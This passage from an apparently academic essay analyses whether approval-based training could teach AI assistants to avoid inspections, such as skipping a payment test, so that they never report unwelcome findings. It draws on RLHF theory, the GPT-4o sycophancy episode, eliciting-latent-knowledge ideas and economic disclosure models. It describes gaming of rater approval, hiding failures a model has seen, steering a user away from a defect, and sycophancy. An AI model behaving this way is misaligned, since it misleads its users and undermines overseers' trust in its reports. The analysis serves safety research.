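These comparisons describe how the finished model behaves. A model that had copied excuse-making from human writing could pass all of them as strategically ignorant before any approval training took place. The functional reading also makes a claim about history, so it requires a comparison over time. Let $h$ be the share of runs in which the model inspects when a bad result would be harmless, and $u$ the share when a bad result would be unwelcome. Writing 0 for before approval training and 1 for after, the change that matters is

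$$D = (h_1 - u_1) - (h_0 - u_0)$$

In an invented example, a model starts at 80% for harmless findings and 78% for unwelcome ones, and ends at 75% and 50%. The gap grows from 2 to 25 percentage points, so $D$ is 23 points. If the model had merely learned to save effort, it might have ended at 60% and 58%, and $D$ would be zero even though it inspected much less. Researchers should also calculate $D$ for a copy trained equally long on a reward unrelated to approval, because extra training alone might change the gap.

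The method can miss some strategic ignorance. If payment tests often failed during training and database tests usually passed, a policy could learn to skip payment tests whatever a particular developer hoped to hear. It would skip them because doing so had been rewarded in training, but changing the developer's hopes wouldn't affect this, so $D$ could be close to zero. To detect this, researchers would need to group inspections by how their results had affected reward during training, and check whether the model had stopped doing the ones whose results had lowered its approval.

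Several of the explanations can also be true of the same model. It might skip slow tests to save effort and skip fast tests that tend to give unwelcome results. If the model inspected less often when the findings would be unwelcome, that would show that avoidance causes some of the skipping, but not that it causes most of it.

### Why the model's own explanation is not enough

Asking the assistant why it skipped the test would be much easier, but its answer might not reveal the real reason. If it said the test was slow, that could be an accurate report from a model saving effort, a cover story from a model concealing a result, or a plausible guess from a model that has no access to the cause of its behaviour.

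People also give explanations that are sincere but mistaken. Mele discusses an experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, who asked people to keep a forearm in cold water until they could no longer stand it. Before a second attempt, the researchers told some participants that higher tolerance was a sign of a healthy heart and told others that lower tolerance was. Participants tended to shift their tolerance in the direction they had been told was healthy, but most denied having tried to.

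Quattrone and Tversky inferred that many of these people believed at some level that they had shifted on purpose. Mele thinks this inference is unnecessary. The participants wanted a sign of good health and believed that a shift would be one, which could change their behaviour without any belief, conscious or unconscious, about what they were doing. If Mele is right, even a perfectly honest person may have nothing accurate to report. Brown and Walasek make a similar point about choices in general, since deliberation often seems to come after a decision.

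A trained model's explanation of its behaviour may also be unreliable because raters may have scored such explanations during training. If they preferred "I ran out of time" to "I didn't want to find a failure", training could have made the first reason more common, whatever the real cause. It would still be useful evidence if the model wrote in its reasoning that it would skip the test because a failure would upset the developer, especially if its behaviour changed with the developer's wishes. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence, since habit or selection can produce avoidance without any reasoning.

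Researchers can look inside the network instead of relying on the model's word, but they can also misread what they find there. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackheim played people recordings of voices and found that some who failed to identify their own voice still showed the skin responses that usually accompany recognition. They took this as a sign of a hidden belief that the voice was their own. Mele objects that the body may react at a lower threshold than belief requires, and notes that another team found similar responses to the voices of acquaintances. A signal in a network that tends to appear before tests fail could likewise reflect unfamiliar code or a long file, so researchers would have to show that it tracks the result the model expects before treating it as a suspicion.

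## How could training on approval reward not knowing?

Whether an assistant gains approval by not knowing about a problem depends on how much raters dislike bad news, whether they can tell that the assistant skipped a check, and how often they discover a missed problem before scoring the response.

### The release example in numbers

The numbers in this example are made up to show how the argument works. Suppose the release has a payment defect with probability 0.3 and the payment test always detects it. Raters score a reassuring answer at 0.9 and an answer that reports a defect at 0.5. But a reassuring answer scores 0 if the defect surfaces before the rating, perhaps because a customer's payment fails that afternoon. Let $h$ be the chance that an undisclosed defect surfaces before the rating.

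An assistant that runs the test and reports the result gives reassurance 70% of the time and bad news 30% of the time, so on average it earns

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.78$$

An assistant that reassures without looking earns 0.9 unless there is a defect and it surfaces, which happens with probability $0.3h$. Its average is

$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.3h) = 0.9 - 0.27h$$

Skipping the test earns 0.12 more than running it if defects never surface before the rating, and 0.15 less if they always do. The two earn the same when $h$ is about 0.44.

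The probability of a defect has no effect on the break-even point, because more frequent defects raise the cost of looking and the cost of not looking in proportion. Only the three scores matter:

$$h^* = \frac{\text{reassurance} - \text{bad news}}{\text{reassurance} - \text{exposed reassurance}} = \frac{0.9 - 0.5}{0.9 - 0} \approx 0.44$$

If raters rated bad news 0.8 instead of 0.5, $h^*$ would fall to 0.11, and ignorance would earn more reward than knowing only where defects rarely came to light.

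Coding assistants can also fix some of the defects they find. If the assistant fixed half of them, and raters gave "I found a problem and fixed it" the full 0.9, looking would earn 0.84 and the break-even chance would halve to 0.22. The incentive against looking is therefore strongest for problems the assistant can report but not fix.

The assistant could also say, "The changes look fine, but I have not checked the payment code." Suppose raters give this answer 0.6 and don't lower the score if a defect surfaces later. The answer then earns less than running the test. Unqualified reassurance also earns slightly more than this answer, even if every defect surfaces (0.63), so among assistants that skip the test, training would favour the ones that don't mention skipping it.

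But the candid answer and "looks fine" rest on the same evidence. Raters who could tell that nobody had run the test would presumably give both about 0.6, and looking would then score higher than not looking, whatever the value of $h$. Even if defects never surface, unchecked reassurance must score above 0.78 for not looking to score higher. The argument therefore holds only if raters take off less than 0.12, if anything, for the missing test.

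A higher score for evidence, such as 0.95 for "I ran the payment test and it passed", would raise the average for looking to 0.815. That is still less than the 0.9 for not looking when defects never surface. With those scores, looking would have the higher average only if fewer than one release in nine had a defect.

### From higher scores to less inspection

In a standard idealization of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The optimisation strength $\beta$ is the reciprocal of $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a weaker penalty means a larger $\beta$.

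Suppose that the assistant starts out running the test half the time, that $h = 0$ and that $\beta = 5$. Its inspection rate after training is

$$\frac{0.5\,e^{5 \times 0.78}}{0.5\,e^{5 \times 0.78} + 0.5\,e^{5 \times 0.9}} \approx \frac{49}{49 + 90} \approx 0.35$$

The exponent uses the expected reward because the assistant can choose whether to run the test but not its result. Inspection falls from 50% to about 35%, although nobody penalized it directly.

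If the assistant could recognize risky code before testing it, testing would fall more for that code than for the rest. For example, some pattern in the changes might appear in every defective release and in no others. For releases with the pattern, testing earns 0.5 and reassurance earns 0.9, so the same training cuts testing from 50% to about 12%. For the rest, both choices earn 0.9 and testing stays at 50%, so the decline is confined to the releases where testing is most useful. Recognizing a perfect pattern would amount to knowing about the defect, though, so a real suspicion would produce a result between this and the uniform fall.

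Shapira and colleagues prove a general result about how this kind of training changes behaviour. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, let $g(x,y)$ measure the behaviour of interest. For example, $g$ could be 1 if the response endorses a false belief and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z_x(\beta)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g(x,y),\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}\right)$$

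Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting policy and $\pi_\beta^*$ is the policy after ideal training at strength $\beta$. Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over responses from the policy in its subscript, so the left side is the change in how common the behaviour is. On the right, $r(x,y)$ is the learned reward, and the covariance is positive when responses that show more of the behaviour tend to have a larger $e^{\beta r}$. $Z_x(\beta)$, the average of $e^{\beta r}$ under the starting policy, is always positive, so it affects the size of the change but not its direction.

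Training therefore raises any behaviour that covaries with exponentiated reward among the starting policy's own responses, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. For behaviour that is either present or absent, the change becomes

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

where $p$ is the starting rate, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ for responses with and without the behaviour. With the release numbers this is $0.25 \times (49 - 90)/70$, or about −0.15, the same fall of 15 percentage points.

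Shapira and colleagues remark that training barely amplifies sycophancy when the starting model is already confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user thinks, because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when $p$ is near 0 or 1. Likewise, an assistant that ran the test 99% of the time before training would still run it 98% of the time after training at $\beta = 5$.

Stronger optimisation can still overcome a high starting rate of inspection. In the release example, training multiplies the odds of inspection by $e^{-0.12\beta}$, so at $\beta = 50$ the assistant that began at 99% would end at about 20%. A high starting rate slows the change a great deal, but only a policy that never skips the test is completely unaffected.

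Strong optimisation can also reverse the direction of the change. When $\beta$ is small, average rewards determine the direction, but a large $\beta$ gives most of the weight to the highest rewards. In one of Shapira and colleagues' counterexamples, agreeing responses always earn 1, while corrections usually earn nothing but occasionally earn far more, so weak optimisation favours agreement and strong optimisation favours correction. Similarly, if a policy occasionally reported failures in a way that raters scored very highly, strong training might make inspection more common.

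Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, so applying their theorem to inspection is an inference rather than one of their findings. The theorem allows $g$ to be any bounded measure of behaviour, including whether the assistant ran a test. But it assumes that the policy generates the whole response, whereas test results come from outside, which is why the release example uses expected rewards. It also assumes unlimited comparison data and training that reaches the exact optimum. Most importantly, nobody appears to have measured the covariance between inspection and reward.

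### How rater bias enters the reward

A reward model learns from raters' choices, so it also learns any consistent bias in them. To trace how this happens, Shapira and colleagues compare pairs of responses in which one endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they convert the probability $P$ that raters prefer the endorsement to log-odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, so 60% becomes about 0.41 and 50% becomes 0. The average over all such pairs is their measure of rater bias.

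Reward models are usually fitted with a formula in which the log-odds that one response beats another equal the difference between their scores. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, their average bias towards endorsing therefore equals the average reward gap between endorsing and correcting. If that gap is positive, optimisation will make endorsement more common, at least when the optimisation is weak. If the reward model fits the choices imperfectly, this conclusion is safe only when the bias exceeds a margin that depends on the errors.

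Endorsement can win most comparisons without creating a positive gap in average reward. Suppose that nine in ten endorsing responses beat the correction 60% of the time, while the tenth, which endorses something dangerous, beats it 1% of the time. Endorsement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are about −0.09, so correction earns more reward on average. If raters occasionally caught an unfounded reassurance and rejected it almost unanimously, those few cases could outweigh many mild preferences for reassurance.

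Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in practice. For each prompt containing a user's mistake or a challenge to a correct answer, they generated 64 responses that sided with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. They scored all 128 with public reward models, the largest of which had about 7 billion parameters. The accurate responses earned the higher average reward on most prompts, but siding with the user earned more on roughly 30% to 40% of them.

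The gap also predicted whether optimisation would increase sycophancy. The researchers sampled several responses from a separate model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more responses, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured siding with the user and fell on the others. But the two sets of 64 came from different instructions and may have differed in style, so part of the gap could reflect a preference for assertive or encouraging language. Companies also often use larger reward models than those tested, although the larger models in the test showed about as much tilt as the smaller ones.

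Using more raters helps with random mistakes, but it doesn't remove a bias the raters share. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) presents evidence that inconsistent annotators shift results in a particular direction. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stressful working conditions could push many raters' choices the same way, and they propose a way to test this. Neither paper shows a shared bias against bad news.

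### What raters like

Several studies find that people like agreement. In two experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones. Shapira and colleagues cite a finding by Sharma and others that people were more likely to prefer responses matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

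A 9% advantage is much smaller than the 80% advantage that reassurance has over bad news in the release example. If the advantage there were only 9% and an exposed defect still scored 0, $h^*$ would be about 0.08. The comparison is loose, because participants were not rating reports of failed tests and their rating scale is not a reward. But it suggests that a preference of this size would favour ignorance mainly where missed problems almost never surface before the rating.

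Research on how raters respond to confidence suggests how they would treat an answer that says "I have not checked." *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalize admissions of uncertainty and reward fluent, confident answers, but it is a philosophical paper and doesn't measure this. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined preference data and found that annotators were biased against language that weakened a claim, and that the reward model showed the same pattern. Annotators did not favour emphatic certainty, though, and chose plain statements slightly more often.

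This fits the scores in the illustration fairly well, since "looks fine" is a plain statement and "I have not checked" weakens it. But raters who penalize vague hedging may still value a specific warning that identifies the test to run, so we can't infer the size of the penalty for such a warning from the general bias against weakened language.

Raters may also reward answers for looking complete. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers because they look more helpful, among the common errors in preference data. An assistant could exploit this bias by summarizing every file it read and leaving out the test it didn't run. But running the test and describing the result would also make the answer longer, so the bias doesn't clearly favour ignorance.

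The closest evidence about inspection itself comes from questions, since asking the user is one way to find things out. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) found questions in 13.77% of preferred responses and 18.35% of rejected ones in a widely used set of synthetic preference data. They also counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I understand" in simulated conversations with models trained on human feedback. These became about 7% less common after one kind of preference training and 12% less common after another.

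The result supports the idea that preference training can discourage a model from seeking information, but the models were small and are now old, and the count includes acknowledgements, which gather no information. In another experiment by Shaikh and colleagues, follow-up questions fell from about 20% to 16% of messages after preference training, though the margins of error overlapped. Clarifying questions were rare before and after. None of the questions was specifically about something the user would rather not hear.

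More recently, however, *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people were more satisfied and felt better understood when an AI assistant asked them two clarifying questions before answering. In the study, 180 people used the assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or buying a smart lock, and half of them received an answer straight away.

The timing of the judgement may explain the difference. Zheng and colleagues' participants judged an assistant after seeing the answer its questions had led to. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that preference data often reflects judgements of a single reply, and at that point a question has given the user work but no benefit yet. A payment test differs from both cases because the assistant can run it before replying, and the developer notices only the delay.

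However, people who answered clarifying questions spent less time reviewing the response and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it broke a requirement they had been given. The questions asked about preferences, such as whether they would install the lock themselves, so the answers could hardly be unwelcome. An assistant could therefore earn approval by asking harmless questions while avoiding the ones likely to uncover a problem.

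### What raters cannot see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is an early formal treatment of raters who see only part of what happened. In its model, the rater forms a belief about the rest and scores the result they expect. Standard RLHF then trains the policy to do work that looks good to this rater.

Lang and colleagues compare this policy with the one that would serve the rater best. If what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and each policy is best only by its own standard, the trained policy must have at least one of two faults. It leads the rater to overestimate its results more than the better policy would ("deceptive inflation"), or it sacrifices real performance to stop the rater from underestimating them ("overjustification").

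One of the paper's examples closely resembles a skipped test. An agent has to install a software package, NumPy, and by default the installation prints a message only if something goes wrong. A rater who sees nothing about NumPy in the log cannot tell whether the installation succeeded or never happened. In a simulation where the rater was 90% sure that no message meant success, the trained agent skipped the installation. When the rater was only 10% sure, the agent installed NumPy but printed a long log that the rater didn't want.

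A developer who assumes that "looks fine" means the tests passed resembles the trusting rater. But in the mathematical model, the policy can see everything that happens, including what the rater can't. Lang and colleagues therefore show that hidden omissions can be rewarded, but not that ignorance can. They also note that a perfectly rational rater who knew the agent's exact policy would give correct feedback on average without seeing anything. In the release example, such a rater would know how often "looks fine" came from an assistant that hadn't looked, and would score that answer lower accordingly.

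Raters can also miss errors that they have the information to find. In a pilot study, Zheng and colleagues showed 21 people one response that broke a stated requirement and another that contradicted its own sources. Six people (29%) noticed the broken requirement and one (5%) noticed the contradiction. Both rates are below the break-even chance of 44%. The pilot was tiny, though, and trained raters might do better.

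The way developers collect ratings can change what raters notice. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors ranked at least four answers to the same prompt. Suppose an assistant runs the payment test half the time and the release is defective. For any reassuring answer in a set of four, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one of the other three reports the failure. The contractor would then read "looks fine" next to "the payment test fails", and if they believed the second answer, they would probably mark down the first. This is equivalent to an $h$ of about 0.88, twice the break-even value, so these comparisons would reward running the test.

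This protection weakens as the assistant runs the test less often. Once it runs the test less than about 18% of the time, the chance that at least one of the three other answers reveals the defect falls below 0.44, and the comparisons start to reward skipping the test. Whether a policy learns to run the test could therefore depend on how often it did so at the start of training. Thumbs-up buttons offer less protection, because the user usually judges one answer without seeing what another attempt would have found.

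### Would raters rather not be told?

Training can reward ignorance even if nobody wants it. A contractor who scores answers has no stake in the release, and might give the failure report a lower score only because it seems less helpful or less complete. The developer who asked the question has a stake in the release, so she has reason both to want the truth and to hope for reassurance.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* suggests that people seek out interactions that let them keep seeing themselves as generous and honourable. This may give them a reason to avoid some facts about themselves, as in the experiments on moral wiggle room. This motive probably matters more when someone asks whether they treated a friend badly than when they ask about payment code, although a developer may also take pride in her work.

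Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that training makes a model more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. That person may share a mistake in the prompt and so prefer the response that repeats it, whereas an independent rater is less likely to share it. If developers' hopes affect ratings in the same way as their beliefs, independent raters would also rate bad news more fairly. However, an independent rater usually doesn't learn how the release went, while the developer may find out before she gives her rating. Independent raters could therefore reduce the bias against bad news but also make a missed defect less likely to affect the score.

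### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User approval can make a widely used product sycophantic, as OpenAI found when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

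The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." OpenAI also said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift.

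OpenAI's testing did not catch the problem. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no evaluation for sycophancy. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call." OpenAI had used approval both to train the update and to decide whether to release it, so the release decision was a poor check on the training.

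In an earlier announcement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In the release example, short-term feedback means a low $h$, because a developer who rates an answer as soon as she reads it cannot take into account a payment that fails the next morning.

The episode is good evidence that a change in reward signals can make a widely used model more agreeable, and that the people it pleases may not object at first. It is weaker evidence about which change was responsible, because OpenAI made several at once and published no experiment that separated their effects. The episode also concerns only what the model told users, and OpenAI's account does not compare how often the old and new versions searched for information or opened a file before answering.

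## Why would a model stay ignorant rather than know and conceal?

An assistant that runs the payment test and sees it fail can still tell the developer that the release looks fine. If it is willing to hide failures, it loses only time by running the test.

Knowing about a fault may also help the assistant conceal it. Suppose the test shows that payments fail only for foreign cards. The assistant could suggest that the developer try the release with a domestic card, and she would see nothing wrong before rating the answer. An assistant that hadn't looked might just as easily suggest a foreign card.

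Economists have a general version of this objection. Trimmer and colleagues explain that in standard models of rational choice, the expected value of free information is never negative, because people can use it when it helps them choose better and ignore it when it doesn't. If the same holds for AI models, approval training should favour models that know a lot and conceal the bad news.

Knowledge a model gained before approval training seems even less likely to be lost. The model learned about payment libraries while predicting text, and that knowledge also helps it write code and fix bugs, so losing it would lower the model's reward on other tasks. Changing what the model says about a release probably takes a much smaller adjustment than removing what it knows about payments. Approval training may therefore change what a model says without changing what it believes. Researchers can check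 this by measuring the model's internal beliefs before and after the training.

### A model that reports what people would believe

The classic picture of such a model comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The paper describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed sequence of actions and forecasts what the vault's camera will show. The system then searches for actions whose forecast looks good to people.

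Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so that people watching the video would see a safe diamond. But the predictor could hardly forecast that video correctly without representing the tampering somewhere, so in that sense it "knows" about the tampering.

An obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train it on simple cases where they are confident of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both do well in this training. A *direct translator* finds the relevant facts in the predictor's model of the world and puts them into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

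As long as people are right about the simple cases, the two reporters give identical answers, so the training data gives no reason to prefer either. If people sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies those mistakes. Their answers differ later, when the system finds a plan too complicated for people to follow. The direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe because a person watching the video would think so.

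Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a training method would fail, rather than predicting that training will produce a human simulator. To simplify, they assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks. When ARC announced the work, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

Concealment looks natural in the vault example partly because the predictor is trained to forecast accurately, which rewards knowing the truth. The human simulator never uses facts that people lack. If the predictor lost those facts but the forecast video stayed the same, the simulator's answers would not change. The example therefore applies best to knowledge that a model keeps for reasons other than approval, such as what it learned from text prediction. The assistant has no comparable source for the result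 of the payment test, which doesn't exist until it runs the test. It can say what the developer would believe using only the information she has.

Knowledge does help the vault system in another way, because it has to predict what the camera will show to find actions that fool people. Knowledge similarly helps an assistant that steers the developer towards a domestic card. Whether we should expect the assistant to look therefore depends on how much it gains from steering and how much it loses by knowing.

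### When not looking earns more

The release example can include both, again with invented numbers. The chance of a defect (0.3) and the scores for reassurance (0.9), bad news (0.5) and exposed reassurance (0) stay the same. Running the test now lowers the score by $c = 0.02$, perhaps because raters dislike the delay. An undisclosed defect surfaces before the rating 40% of the time if the assistant hasn't looked, but only 10% of the time if it has looked and can steer the developer away from the problem.

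Trainers may also be able to prove, for instance from the command log, that the assistant had seen the failure it left out. Let $k$ be the average number of points they deduct for each hidden failure. An assistant that looks and hides failures then earns

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times (0.9 \times 0.9 - k) - 0.02 = 0.853 - 0.3k$$

The other two assistants never pay $k$, so their averages stay the same:

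| What the assistant does | $k = 0$ | $k = 0.1$ | $k = 0.3$ | $k = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks and reports failures | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| Looks and hides failures | 0.853 | 0.823 | 0.763 | 0.703 |
| Does not look | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.792 |

When trainers deduct little or nothing, hiding failures earns the most, as the objection predicts. Once the deduction $k$ exceeds about 0.2, not looking for failures earns the most. Raising $k$ further never makes honest reporting the best choice, because the deduction applies only to known falsehoods, and an assistant that hasn't looked cannot tell one.

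More generally, let $p$ be the chance of a defect, $R$ the score for reassurance, and $h_0$ and $h_1$ the chances that an undisclosed defect surfaces without and with knowledge. Not looking earns more than hiding when

$$c + pk > pR\,(h_0 - h_1)$$

The left side is the reward the assistant loses by knowing, and the right side is the reward it gains by steering. If knowing gave the assistant no way to steer, the right side would be zero, and even the smallest loss from knowing would make ignorance more rewarding than concealment.

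This is consistent with the economists' result, which concerns free information that people can use or ignore as they like. Trimmer and colleagues list exceptions, and two apply here. One is that acquiring information can signal to others that one has it, which $k$ represents. The other is that people may be unable to stop themselves from responding to information. An assistant that reliably reports whatever it sees is in this position. It cannot hide failures to get the 0.853, so not looking is its highest-scoring option even at $k = 0$.

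Averages alone don't show what training would produce, because training also shapes what the assistant says after it sees a failure. At $k = 0.1$, hiding a failure earns 0.71 and reporting it earns 0.5. That difference of 0.21 is much larger than the gap of about 0.03 between not looking and looking honestly.

Suppose the assistant starts out running the test half the time and hiding 2% of the failures it sees. The table applies the idealized training described earlier, with optimisation strength $\beta$, to both choices. (The calculation for running the test allows for the penalty on changing what the assistant says afterwards.)

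| | Runs the test | Hides a failure it has seen |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% |
| $k = 0.1$, $\beta = 5$ | 46% | 6% |
| $k = 0.1$, $\beta = 50$ | 59% | over 99% |
| $k = 0.3$, $\beta = 5$ | 46% | 2% |
| $k = 0.3$, $\beta = 50$ | 17% | 3% |

Weak training makes little difference, and most of the defects the developer doesn't hear about are ones the assistant never saw. Under strong training, the size of the deduction matters a great deal. With a small deduction, the assistant looks more often than it did before training but hides nearly everything it finds. With the larger one, it is honest about 97% of the failures it sees but seldom looks. A test for lying would show a huge improvement between the two. The developer does benefit from the larger deduction, since she learns of 16% of defects instead of almost none, but the untrained assistant reported 49%.

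Preference training with a lie detector can lead to either honesty or evasion, according to *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025).

### Firms that would rather not test

Economists found a similar incentive in markets, where a duty to disclose what one knows can discourage finding out. They start from a result called unravelling, reviewed in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010). If sellers know how good their products are and can prove it for free, the seller with the best product will do so to stand out. The seller with the second-best product then has the same reason, and so on. Buyers conclude that anyone still silent has the worst product.

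Unravelling requires sellers to know their own quality. A seller who may never have tested the product has an innocent explanation for saying nothing.

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) let sellers decide whether to test their products. They reach a conclusion they call paradoxical: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose." If disclosure is voluntary and testing is free, a silent seller may well have tested the product and hidden the result, so buyers assume the worst. If sellers must disclose whatever they know, silence means that the seller didn't test. Buyers then assume average quality, which the seller can accept without testing.

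Testing usually costs money. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products are likely to do. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good news and withholds bad news. If it must publish both, the information is worth less to it, so fewer firms pay to get it. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might limit its studies of side effects if it had to publish all the findings. Polinsky and Shavell note that, in the extreme, a duty to disclose would defeat itself because firms would have little to disclose.

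An assistant trained to report whatever it finds resembles a firm that must disclose its test results. The assistant could have an even stronger incentive to avoid testing. In economic models of mandatory disclosure, buyers know that a silent firm hasn't tested its product, and they adjust what they pay. But a rater who takes "looks fine" to mean "tested and fine" gives an untested release full marks.

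Less testing isn't always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that lets somebody increase a thing's value from information that only reveals its value. He finds that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. Buyers may need to be allowed to keep quiet, since otherwise they might not acquire information that is useful to society. Polinsky and Shavell find that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better overall, partly because firms discover and publish more good news when disclosure is voluntary. The payment test clearly provides the first kind of information, since a developer who learns of the defect can fix it.

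*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) drops Shavell's assumption that buyers and sellers start out equally well informed. In its example, a woman who has lived in a house for ten years suspects that underground water threatens the foundations. A surveyor could find out, which would let her or a buyer deal with any damage. But if she must show buyers any survey she commissions, she may prefer not to commission one, so that buyers assume her house has only an ordinary risk. Since owners of sounder houses do pay for surveys, so that buyers don't mistake them for sellers like her, the houses that most need a survey are the least likely to get one.

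Suspicion has a similar effect in the release example. If the changes look risky enough to raise the chance of a defect from 0.3 to 0.6, the advantage of not looking, compared with looking and reporting honestly, grows from 0.032 to 0.044.

Heavier penalties for hiding known facts don't necessarily help in markets either. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) studies a seller who owes damages for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. Raising the damages, or the chance of catching the seller, makes the seller disclose *less* often. Presumably buyers who expect compensation are less worried by silence. This result concerns disclosure, not testing, so it is a separate reason to be cautious about heavier penalties.

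The incentive to stay ignorant changes when ignorance is no defence. Under strict liability, firms pay for the harm their products cause, however careful they were. Polinsky and Shavell find that mandatory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect, because customers who can count on full compensation don't need to know the risk. Firms still use what they know about the risk, because they set prices to reflect the harm they expect to pay for. The equivalent in training would be to deduct points when the assistant fails to report a defect, whether or not it knew about it.

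Governments can also require the test itself, but Polinsky and Shavell point out that regulators know too little to do this well. American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. An assistant required to run one named test could similarly skip the harder ones.

### Yes-men

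Employees, like AI models, are often rewarded according to someone's opinion of their work. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows that workers have an incentive to agree with their supervisors when pay depends on the supervisor's subjective evaluation. The incentive arises even if the supervisor isn't vain, because the firm wants to reward effort and has no better way to judge it.

The blog post *Why Yes Men* describes a boss who needs to estimate a number, such as the best value for some part of a design. An employee can investigate, and the harder they work, the more accurate their estimate becomes. The boss also has a rough estimate. If nobody will ever learn more about the true number, the boss can judge the employee only by how close the two estimates are.

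Whether this rewards investigation depends on what the employee knows about the boss's view. An employee who knows nothing about it does best to investigate, because the boss's estimate is probably near the truth. One who has a hint of the boss's estimate will shade the report towards it, which is a mild form of concealment. An employee who knows the estimate exactly can repeat it, and investigating adds nothing to their pay.

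A developer who writes "I'm sure this one is solid" has told the assistant what she expects. If her rating depended only on whether the assistant agreed with her, it would gain nothing by running the test. When she asks a neutral question, the assistant knows less about what she expects and has more reason to run the test. It also has more reason if a payment could fail before she rates the answer, because the failure would give her better evidence than her first guess.

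Prendergast concludes that firms may do best to give up incentive pay so that workers have reason to stay honest, even though this weakens the incentive to work hard. The theory explains agreement better than ignorance, because the typical yes-man in it has done the work and knows that the boss is wrong.

### Self-deception as an aid to deceiving others

A deceiver might be better off not knowing the truth. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers (2011) argue that people evolved to deceive themselves because this helps them deceive others. Someone who believes a false story shows none of the signs that may give away a knowing liar. Self-deception also saves the mental effort that lying usually takes.

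In the release example, the risk of showing such signs is part of $k$. For a language model, a trainer might find evidence of concealment in its written reasoning or in the activity inside the network. The theory's main claim then corresponds to the case where $k$ is large enough that the risk of exposure outweighs the advantages of knowing.

*Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive* (2011), one of the critical commentaries published alongside the article, objects that people who believe their own stories aren't lying, and that the evidence contradicts von Hippel and Trivers's claim that people are good at detecting lies. If listeners rarely notice lies, people gain little by deceiving themselves. Similarly, where trainers can seldom tell what a model knew, $k$ is small and hiding failures is likely to earn more reward than ignorance. Better lie detection could raise $k$ and strengthen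 the incentive not to know.

Harnad (2011) asks why "unconscious robots" would misinform themselves to misinform others more effectively. He thinks that if people were merely machines for surviving and reproducing, self-deception would pose no problem, and that the real puzzle is what consciousness does. His question is a fair challenge to anyone who expects AI models to deceive themselves. But in the release example, ignorance brings more reward because knowledge leaves evidence that trainers punish, and this requires no consciousness. The assistant also doesn't have to misinform itself, since it can choose not to run the test.

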